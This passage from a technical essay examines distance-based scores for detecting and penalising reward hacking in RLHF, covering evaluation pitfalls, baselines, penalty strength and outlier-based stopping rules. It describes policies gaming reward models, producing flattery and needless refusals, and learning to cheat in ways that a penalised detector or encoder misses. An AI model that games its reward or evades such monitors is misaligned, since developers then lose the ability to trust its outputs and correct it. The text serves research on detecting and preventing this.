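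AUROC ignores the size of a mistake. Reversing two responses of nearly equal quality counts as much as preferring nonsense to a good answer. With gold rewards, the developer can also correlate the score with the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The two models use different units, and each has an arbitrary constant for every prompt, so the rewards need adjusting first:

error(x, y) = (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) / s_r − (g(x, y) − ḡ(x)) / s_g

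Here r is the proxy reward and g is the gold reward. Their averages over the reference policy's responses to the same prompt are r̄(x) and ḡ(x), and s_r and s_g are the typical spreads around those averages. Suppose the reference responses have an average proxy reward of 1 with a spread of 1.5, and an average gold reward of 1 with a spread of 2. A response with a proxy reward of 4 and a gold reward of 2 is then 2 spreads above the proxy average but only 0.5 above the gold average, so the error is 1.5. Averaging over the current policy's responses instead would hide any overrating that they all share.

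The correlation with the absolute error is also worth computing. If responses at distance 1 have no error and those at distance 5 have errors of +3 and −3 equally often, distance's correlation with the signed error is 0, but its correlation with the absolute error is 1. Such a score can be used to find unreliable rewards, but not to identify which ones are too high.

The third measure is accuracy by decile. The developer sorts the pairs by score, divides them into ten equal groups and computes the reward model's accuracy in each. This shows where a threshold would help, which a single AUROC can't. Suppose accuracy is 80% in the nine lower deciles and 40% in the top one. If the score doesn't predict errors within a decile, its AUROC is 60%. The AUROC is also 60% if accuracy falls steadily from 86% in the lowest decile to 66% in the highest. In the first case, a threshold at the top decile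 removes pairs that the reward model mostly ranks incorrectly, whereas any threshold in the second case removes mostly correct rankings.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a coarser version with two groups. It compares the reward model's error on the half of the samples with the lowest uncertainty with its error on randomly selected samples. Most of the uncertainty methods it tested beat random selection, but their performance varied between datasets, so a score that works on one dataset needs to be tested again on the next.

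### Cheap baselines

A distance score takes work to build and maintain, so it should predict errors better than quantities the developer already has. Response length is the simplest of these. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty methods on question answering, using seven ways to decide whether an answer was correct. When correctness depended on word overlap or embedding similarity with a reference answer, token and character counts were competitive with the uncertainty methods. When another language model judged correctness, these counts came last.

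The length counts did well partly because the labels were biased. Santilli and colleagues show that random labelling errors only pull AUROC towards 50%, but errors related to the score can push it up or down. Similarly, if a gold model unfairly marks down long responses, a reward model that ranks them correctly will appear wrong, and any distance that grows with length will appear to predict its mistakes. Santilli and colleagues found that language-model judges agreed best with people, but they recommend checking the judge against human labels before using it on a new task. Their own check used 450 answers, each labelled by four people.

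The proxy reward is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. If the two rewards have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the proxy reward also has a correlation of 0.5 with the error. A high proxy reward is therefore already a warning sign. It also forces a large Mahalanobis distance in the reward model's own features, so the distance can seem to predict the error only because it rises with the reward.

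The KL divergence baseline for a single response is its log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the reference policy. Training software usually computes this difference already for the KL penalty. The fourth baseline is the number of training steps completed, which requires no extra computation.

Few published tests include such baselines, but *IR³* (2026) does. It detects reward hacking by reconstructing the reward that a policy has learned to pursue. Its AUROC was 86% to 91%, substantially better than that of the proxy reward or of simple rules for each type of hacking. It also compared win rates at matched response length, to check that improved policies hadn't won by changing the length of their answers.

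### When distance and error both grow with training

During training, the policy's responses move away from the reference set. If the policy is also exploiting the reward model, the reward error grows too. Pooling responses from all stages then produces a strong correlation between distance and error, even if distance doesn't predict which responses within a stage have the errors.

Four responses are enough to show this.

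| Stage | Distance | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0 |
| Early | 2 | 0 |
| Late | 4 | 3 |
| Late | 5 | 3 |

The mean distance is 3 and the mean error is 1.5. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 9. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the distances and 9 for the errors, so the correlation is 9/√(10 × 9) = 0.95. AUROC looks even better, at 100%, because both responses with errors have larger distances than both responses without errors.

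Within each stage, however, the distance rises by 1 and the error doesn't change. A penalty based on this distance would push the late policy from the response at distance 5 towards the one at distance 4, which is just as overrated. The stage alone also predicts the error perfectly, so the distance adds no information about the error beyond what the step counter provides.

More data from the same run wouldn't help. A million responses with this pattern would give the same correlation with a tiny confidence interval.

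If a developer wants the score only as a signal to stop training, comparing training stages is reasonable, but the score still has to predict errors better than the step count does. Testing this requires several runs in which errors appear at different times, for example with different seeds or KL penalties. The developer can then check whether, at the same step, the runs with larger average distances also have larger errors. Ten runs provide ten observations per step, however many responses each run contains.

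### Comparing within a stage, within a prompt and at matched reward

The developer computes each measure separately for every checkpoint and then averages the results to remove the effect of stage. Differences between prompts can mislead in the same way. A reward model may make more errors on legal questions than on recipes, and legal answers may also lie farther from the reference set. Distance would then predict error across prompts without helping to choose between two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that policy training makes.

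*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how large this effect can be for quality scores. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

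Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average. These numbers are for a judge, but the same arithmetic applies to any score with a large prompt-level component, including a distance.

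The remedy is to subtract the average for the same prompt and checkpoint from each distance and each error, then correlate what remains. In the four-response example, the distances become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the errors all become zero.

The comparison should also hold the proxy reward constant. A partial correlation does this approximately by removing the part of the relationship that the reward explains:

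partial correlation = (r_de − r_dp r_ep) / √((1 − r_dp²)(1 − r_ep²))

Here r_de is the correlation between distance and error, r_dp is between distance and the proxy reward, and r_ep is between error and the proxy reward. If r_de = 0.42, r_dp = 0.8 and r_ep = 0.5, the partial correlation between distance and error, controlling for the proxy reward, is 0.04, so nearly all of the distance score's apparent predictive value came from the proxy reward.

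*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) matched rewards by selecting 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with proxy rewards above 0.85. Proxy rewards averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, so the reward could hardly separate them. An auditor that uses the reward model's internal representations gave the genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, using only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34.

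The reward model's features can contain information about exploits that is missing from the reward. But the auditor is a trained detector, so an untrained distance may not capture the same information. Matching responses on reward doesn't rule out differences in prompt or source. If the genuine and exploitative responses came from different collections, the auditor could have learned to tell the collections apart.

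A single test can meet all three requirements. The developer takes two responses with almost equal proxy rewards, both generated by the same checkpoint for the same prompt, and checks whether the one with the larger distance has the lower gold reward. Because the proxy rewards match, the response with the lower gold reward is the more overrated one, and a useless distance score would identify it half the time.

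The 20,000 responses described earlier contain 70,000 pairs that share a prompt and a checkpoint. If proxy rewards are roughly Gaussian within each group, about 11% of the pairs, or 7,900, have proxy rewards that differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Human annotators only need to compare the two responses in each of these pairs, so the test doesn't require a gold reward. The developer should run the same test with length and with the log-probability ratio in place of distance, since both can vary within a pair.

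Many of those 7,900 pairs share a prompt, so they are not independent. Suppose each prompt has 40 responses whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. An estimate of the average error from 20,000 responses would then be about as precise as one from 2,270 independent responses. Landesberg handles this by resampling whole prompts 1,000 times and recomputing each measure. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking detectors, also resamples by prompt, and it computes differences in AUROC between detectors on the same examples. This pairing helps because an unusually easy sample raises both AUROCs but changes their difference much less. Neither method captures variation between training runs, which takes more runs to measure.

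### AdvPO's gold-reward test

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested the uncentred distance behind AdvPO with LLaMA models, on Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summaries. For each dataset, a 13-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preference labels. They sampled each label using the Bradley–Terry probability, then deliberately mislabelled 30% of the pairs. They trained the proxy reward model and the policy, each with 7 billion parameters, on separate halves of the preference data. The proxies reached validation accuracies of 69% on dialogue and 76% on summaries.

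They trained the policy with PPO for 1,500 steps. Every 10 steps, they recorded its responses and computed the proxy reward, the gold reward and the distance score. They also measured disagreement within two ensembles of three reward models each, one with 3-billion-parameter models and the other with 7-billion-parameter models. The smaller ensemble was roughly comparable in total size to the single 7-billion-parameter proxy, and they included the larger one only for completeness.

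On both datasets, the distance score rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement in the smaller ensemble tracked the gap less well, and on summaries it didn't rise steadily as the gap grew. Enlarging that ensemble to five models didn't fix this. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their score beats ensembles of comparable size, but their comparison changes the quality of the reward models as well as the method. They suggest that the 3-billion-parameter models were too small to capture the preferences well, so the result doesn't show that distance beats disagreement between equally good models.

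The correlations cover all of training, so they are open to the objection from the four-response example. Zhang and colleagues report no correlation within a step, within a prompt or at matched reward, and don't use the proxy reward or KL divergence as baselines. With the KL penalty switched off, both could have risen along with the gap.

On summaries, the distance score did not rise between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because a score that only measured time would have kept rising, as the Gaussian process did. The smaller ensemble's failure also shows that an uncertainty measure doesn't automatically grow with the gap between the two rewards.

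The correlations support using the score to monitor the average state of a run, at least in this set-up, and suggest that it tracks more than the number of training steps. They don't show whether the score adds information beyond the reward itself, or whether it can identify the overrated response among several answers to one prompt.

The test of InfoRM's compressed layer has different gaps. Miao and colleagues compared hacked and normal responses from the same trained policy, so training stage can't explain why the hacked ones had larger Mahalanobis distances. But the responses answered different prompts, and their rewards weren't matched. If some prompts both provoke needless refusals and lead to unusual embeddings, part of the difference in distance could come from the prompts. The share of responses flagged by their distance test stayed low early in training and rose sharply later, but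 this result has the same weakness as AdvPO's correlations.

### Closer to the data but apparently less safe

Sahoo and colleagues compared three policies in June 2026 and found that the one closest to the training data did the most reward hacking, the reverse of what a distance score should indicate. All three were versions of Qwen3-14B, trained offline with DPO on UltraFeedback with different values of β, the strength of the constraint. The online training used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the average reward from three Qwen3-1.7B reward models. The true reward was the share of exactly correct answers.

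Before online training, they measured each version's cosine distance to a centroid of UltraFeedback examples, using mean-pooled vectors from the second-to-last layer of one reward model. The table compares this distance with the reward models' average disagreement during online training and cumulative reward hacking.

| Offline constraint β | Distance to centroid | Disagreement | Cumulative hacking |
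|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues take this pattern as evidence against making offline training as conservative as possible.

The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for the ordering, but an exact test can't produce one that low with only three policies, because they would fall in that order by chance one time in six. A fourth policy that fit the pattern would have lowered the probability to 1 in 24.

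The hacking measure is also flawed because it depends on the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward, which is arbitrary. It divides the proxy reward and the true reward by their absolute values at the start of training, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up the positive differences over training. A proxy reward that rises from 0.5 to 1.5 triples, but if 1 is added throughout, the same reward rises from 1.5 to 2.5, a factor of only 1.67. A starting reward near zero can make the ratio enormous, which may be why the difference for the least constrained policy fell to about −3 million at one point.

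The text also contradicts itself. The introduction, the caption of the causal diagram and the conclusion place the constrained policy's responses outside the reward model's training distribution, while the measurements and another caption put them closer to it. One caption describes the difference between proxy and true reward as always negative, but that would make the cumulative measure zero for every policy. The proposed cause is that a stronger constraint makes the policy's output less varied, but the entropy, which measures this variety, was almost the same for all three, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix derives the opposite relationship, with entropy rising as β increases.

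The finding is therefore best treated as a reason to test for such reversals. Because GSM8K answers can be checked one by one, Sahoo and colleagues could have run a stronger test. For each policy, they could have compared correct and incorrect answers to the same problem with nearly equal proxy rewards, and counted how often the incorrect answer was farther from the centroid.

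## Using the score during policy training

During policy training, developers can subtract the distance score from the reward to penalize unfamiliar responses, or they can leave the reward unchanged and stop training when too many responses look unfamiliar. These two uses have different requirements for the embedding and the reference set.

A penalty has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt, because one that depends only on the prompt cancels out when those responses are compared. It must also take little compute, since training calculates it for every response at every step. Finally, it has to keep working while training pushes the policy to lower it. The encoder should therefore represent whatever raises the reward, which favours the reward model's own features. The labelled responses are the better reference set, because penalising distance from SFT responses also discourages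 the policy from moving towards text that annotators have compared.

A monitor uses only an average or a share over a few hundred responses, so noise in single scores matters less. Developers can run it every 10 or 50 steps, which leaves time for a second, slower encoder. SFT responses are a reasonable reference set here because a monitor tracks change since the start of training. Every check should use the same prompts, because a new mix of topics could look like drift.

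The same distance score shouldn't serve as both penalty and monitor. Once training penalises the score, the policy tends to keep it low whether or not its responses are good, so a low score no longer shows that the run is healthy.

### The penalised objective and its strength

With a penalty, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − γ d(x, y)

where d is the distance score and γ sets the strength, often with a KL penalty as well. The value of γ converts distance into reward points, so it depends on the scale of both. With γ = 0.1, a response that earns 1 point more than another keeps its lead unless it is more than 10 units farther from the reference set. In 128 dimensions, ordinary Mahalanobis distances are about 11.3 with a standard deviation of 0.7. This penalty therefore hardly affects how ordinary responses rank, but a response at a distance of 30 loses nearly 2 points relative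 to them.

A penalty proportional to distance may not stop drift. Suppose the reward rises by 0.3 for every standard deviation that the policy moves along one coordinate, while the other 127 coordinates stay typical. After the policy moves t standard deviations, the distance is about √(127 + t²), so the policy maximises 0.3t − γ√(127 + t²).

| Strength γ | Where the policy stops |
|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | Never |
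| 0.5 | 8.5 standard deviations |
| 1 | 3.5 standard deviations |

Far from the reference set, each further standard deviation adds almost 1 to the distance and almost γ to the penalty. If γ is 0.3 or less, moving farther always increases the penalised reward. Even with γ = 0.5, the policy moves a long way, because the other coordinates make up most of the distance at first and moving adds little to it. Penalising the squared distance would stop the policy at 0.15/γ standard deviations for any γ, but it would also penalise rare outliers much more heavily. In practice, the policy may stop sooner because the reward levels off or training ends.

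Developers usually choose the strength of the uncertainty penalty by trial. For AdvPO, Zhang and colleagues tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b², where b multiplies the penalty. They kept the value that held the average distance steady late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. Only the first criterion guards against overoptimization, because the validation reward comes from the same reward model that the policy may be exploiting. A judgement of quality independent of that reward model would be a better second criterion.

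They also found that subtracting a penalty acted like lowering the learning rate, so they multiplied the penalised reward by the ratio of the running means before and after subtraction. This correction depends on the zero point of the Bradley–Terry reward, which is arbitrary. If the penalty lowers the mean from 2 to 1, the factor is 2. If 10 is added to every reward, the same penalty lowers the mean from 12 to 11, and the factor is 1.09. Matching the spread of rewards within each prompt avoids the problem.

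Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a strength from the KL penalty instead. Given a range of plausible rewards for one response, their pessimistic reward is

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where β is the KL coefficient and E averages over the plausible rewards. If these are Gaussian with mean r̂ and standard deviation s, the formula becomes r̂ − s²/(2β). With s = 0.5, the penalty is 1.25 points when β = 0.1 and 2.5 points when β = 0.05, so a weaker KL penalty calls for a stronger uncertainty penalty. A distance isn't a standard deviation in reward points, so a developer would first have to estimate how large the reward errors are at each distance.

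Another option is to change how much each response counts. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reweights GRPO's advantages by reward uncertainty, and reports less reward hacking than standard GRPO across three datasets. Reweighting is gentler than subtraction. In the earlier group with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, a weight of 0.25 on the fourth response cuts its advantage from 3 to 0.75, but training still favours it. Subtracting 4 points from its reward lowered the advantage to zero. Reweighting therefore makes sense when an unfamiliar response may be as good as its reward suggests. If the reward is probably too high, subtraction is the better choice.

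### InfoRM's penalty

Miao and colleagues set d to the Mahalanobis distance from SFT responses in InfoRM's compressed layer. They compute the mean and covariance once, before policy training. With 128 numbers per response, each distance takes about 16,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to running the language models.

They trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses in both orders. The table shows the results for InfoRM with the distance penalty on Llama 2 7B.

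| Opponent | Prompts | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM, no penalty | Helpfulness | 28.2% | 47.6% | 24.2% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | Harmlessness | 39.2% | 44.5% | 16.3% |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | Helpfulness | 57.0% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | Harmlessness | 30.0% | 45.8% | 24.2% |

Adding the penalty helps mostly on harmlessness prompts, where policies trained with InfoRM alone still showed some hacking. The 4-point lead on helpfulness prompts is small, and would have a standard error of 2.3 points if GPT-4 had judged 1,000 prompts. The same pattern held for all four base models, though, with leads of 3 to 12 points on helpfulness and 15 to 26 on harmlessness. When Miao and colleagues used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts to reduce hacking, the leads were only 2 points on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness. This fits the idea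 that the penalty helps mainly when there is hacking to prevent.

Compressed features alone weren't always enough to beat a standard reward model with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without a penalty lost to that baseline for two of the four base models, by 27.3% to 25.1% on Llama 3 8B and 37.8% to 29.7% on Qwen2.5 7B. With the distance penalty, InfoRM won for all four.

A penalty strength of γ = 0.1 gave the best win rate on Llama 2 7B. With weaker penalties, the share of outliers rose late in training. Both 0.1 and stronger penalties suppressed outliers, but Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1 because it leaves the policy more freedom. The outlier share is measured with the same distance the penalty uses, so it would fall as γ rises even if quality didn't improve. The win rate is therefore better evidence for choosing 0.1, though that value may not suit a reward model with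 a different scale.

### AdvPO's policy results

Miao and colleagues consider their penalty suitable only for InfoRM's compressed layer. Zhang and colleagues used the ordinary last-layer features of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. They also kept a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. They compared a penalty on each response's uncertainty with AdvPO, which penalises the difference between the policy's average embedding and that of the baseline responses.

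GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its answers conflicted or it declared a tie. The comparisons used 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue, wins to losses | Summaries, wins to losses |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against plain PPO | 33.5% to 27.0% | 50% to 30% |
| AdvPO against per-response penalty | 36.0% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
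| AdvPO against AdvPO without baseline responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |
| AdvPO against PPO with baseline responses | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |

The standard error of a lead is between 5 and 6 points on dialogue and between 7 and 10 on summaries. The per-response penalty's lead over plain PPO on dialogue could therefore be due to chance, but its 20-point lead on summaries probably isn't.

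AdvPO may outperform the per-response penalty because it averages the embeddings, because it uses baseline responses, or both. Zhang and colleagues say the averaging makes the method less cautious, but they don't compare AdvPO without baseline responses to the per-response penalty. The large gap in the third row suggests that the baseline responses matter a great deal, at least for summaries.

PPO with baseline responses, in the fourth row, subtracts the baseline responses' reward from the policy's reward and has no distance penalty. The subtracted reward is constant for a given prompt, so it shouldn't change the best policy, though it may make training less noisy. AdvPO beat plain PPO by 57 points on summaries but beat this version by only 16, less than two standard errors. Some of AdvPO's gain over plain PPO may therefore have little to do with distance.

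The choice of checkpoints also favours AdvPO. For plain PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which may come after true quality has peaked. For AdvPO, they chose a checkpoint with a high reward whose uncertainty hadn't been rising continuously. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the penalty and this stopping rule. Applying the same rule to plain PPO would isolate the effect of the penalty.

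### Stopping training when outliers appear

For monitoring, Miao and colleagues turn their distance into the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, the share of the policy's responses that are outliers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Embed a set of SFT responses and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Embed the policy's responses and compute each one's squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean.
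3. Convert each squared distance into a p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable with as many degrees of freedom as the embedding has dimensions would be at least as large.
4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01.

In 60 dimensions, SFT responses have an average squared distance of 60, and 1% of these responses exceed 88.4. A response counts as an outlier if its squared distance is above 88.4, so one at 95 (p = 0.003) counts but one at 74.4 (p = 0.10) doesn't. If 30 of the policy's 200 responses are outliers, the outlier share is 15%, compared with about 1% expected for SFT responses.

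Frequent checks need a higher alarm level. By chance, 6 or more of 200 ordinary responses exceed the threshold in 1.6% of checks. A run of 1,500 steps with a check every 10 steps would therefore give two or three false alarms, if each check used a fresh sample. Raising the alarm level to 10 responses would reduce this to fewer than one false alarm in 100 runs.

These figures assume that exactly 1% of ordinary responses exceed the threshold. Two footnotes in the InfoRM paper give reasons to doubt this. One covers the filter described earlier, which discards SFT embeddings outside a high-probability ellipsoid. If the filter removes 5% of the SFT responses because they lie beyond the threshold, the test will also classify about 5% of new SFT responses as outliers, so the policy would start with an outlier share of about 5% even with no drift.

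An extra mapping of the compressed vectors, mentioned in the other footnote, preserves local structure and makes hacked responses stand out more. The p-values are then computed from the mapped vectors, which may not be Gaussian even if the originals were. The degrees of freedom must also match the number of dimensions after mapping. If the mapping reduced 128 dimensions to 60 but the test still used 128 degrees of freedom, the threshold would be 168.1 instead of 88.4, and the test would miss most outliers. A developer can measure the outlier share on new SFT responses and use that as the starting level instead of relying on the theory.

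On Llama 2 7B, stopping training based on the outlier share substantially improved a policy trained with a standard reward model. On two datasets, the stopped policy also beat one trained with that reward model and a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues used InfoRM only to monitor these runs, not to supply the reward, so training didn't directly push the policy to lower the distance. But they didn't compare their rule with stopping at a fixed step, which might have worked just as well.

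*EvalStop* (2026) makes that type of comparison for a different signal, the policy's scores on outside evaluations. In a simulation of a platform running both healthy and reward-hacking jobs, 98% of the jobs its stopping rule ended were hacking, and the rule ended 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping at a fixed point and stopping when the loss levelled off both did much worse, because of either false alarms or missed cases. Outside evaluations measure quality more directly than a distance does, but they usually take more resources to run. A developer can therefore check the distance often, run an evaluation when the outlier share rises, and stop only if quality has fallen.

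### How this goes wrong

The distance can rise for several reasons, and a failure can occur while it stays steady. Two other measurements help distinguish these cases: the distance score for new SFT responses to the current prompts, and an outside judgement of the policy's quality. The table applies to runs that use the score only for monitoring.

| Cause | Distance of policy's responses | Distance of new SFT responses | Quality |
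|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization that the encoder represents | Rises | Steady | Falls |
| Real improvement | Rises | Steady | Rises |
| Drift that the encoder ignores | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Outdated reference set | High | High | Varies |
| Embeddings stored from an old reward model | Jumps | Jumps | No sudden change |

A distance penalty may keep the policy from ever producing good but unfamiliar responses. When this happens, reward, distance and quality all level off, while a run with a weaker penalty reaches higher quality. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) shows that good policies can lie far from the data, though it measures this by KL divergence rather than embedding distance. Its method, PET, repeatedly takes the response that the reward model scores highest among several samples and lowers its reward relative to a reference policy's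 responses, while keeping the reward model consistent with the preference labels. On Reddit summaries, selecting responses with the retrained reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. A PPO policy trained on that reward model without any KL penalty moved far from the data, yet generally did as well as or better than established methods.

A developer can reduce the harm by penalising only the distance above a threshold d₀, using the penalty γ max(0, d − d₀). If 99% of held-out familiar responses lie below d₀, those responses keep their full reward. Dai and colleagues have a similar aim when they leave the estimates for supported tokens unchanged. Good responses beyond the threshold are still penalised and need new labels.

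**Directions that the encoder does not represent.** Penalising the distance can steer the policy towards behaviour that the encoder does not represent. Suppose flattery and stock phrases both earn undeserved reward, but the encoder represents only stock phrases. The penalty lowers the net reward for stock phrases but not for flattery, so training favours flattery more. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a policy penalised by a word-based detector learned to cheat in ways the detector missed. The distance stays low during such a shift, so the developer has to look for reward rising while quality falls, or for movement in a second encoder.

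A small KL penalty gives some protection because it depends on token probabilities, not on the encoder. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but doesn't repair the reward, and notes that some recent large-scale training works without one. But one of its two examples used rule-based rewards to train reasoning, so that example provides little evidence about dropping the penalty with a preference-trained reward model.

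The reference set becomes outdated when developers change the prompts or start from a newer SFT model. New SFT responses then also get high distance scores, and a penalty on those scores pulls the policy back towards the older model's style. Rebuilding the reference set from the current policy's responses removes this pull, but it lets the policy drift further unless developers also update the labels.

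*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a similar move for the KL penalty, resetting the reference policy during training. It compared resets with gradient regularization, which penalises large gradients, in three complete pipelines for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model, but clearly worse with weaker ones. Resets for a distance score may likewise be safest when the reward model is accurate enough to need little protection.

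Retraining the reward model can change its embeddings even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose the reference set has a mean of zero and variances of 4 and 0.01 on two coordinates. A typical response at (2, 0.1) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41. If the new model swaps the two coordinates and their weights in the head, every reward is unchanged, but the response moves to (0.1, 2), and its distance under the stored mean and variances is 20. With γ = 0.1, the penalty on this response would rise by almost 2 points.

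The error makes the distance scores of all responses jump when the developer switches models. The developer can detect it before training resumes by scoring a fixed set of familiar responses before and after the switch. A safer method is to store the reward-model version with every mean and covariance and have the software stop if the versions don't match. The penalty strength, γ, also needs checking, because the same γ has half its former effect if the new model's rewards vary twice as much within each prompt.

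These checks matter most to developers who retrain repeatedly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds of retraining, although the gains in performance shrank. Restarting from the base model each round was reliable but limited how much the policy could improve, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting also keeps the reference policy the same, so developers can reuse its responses and only need to re-embed them with the new reward model.
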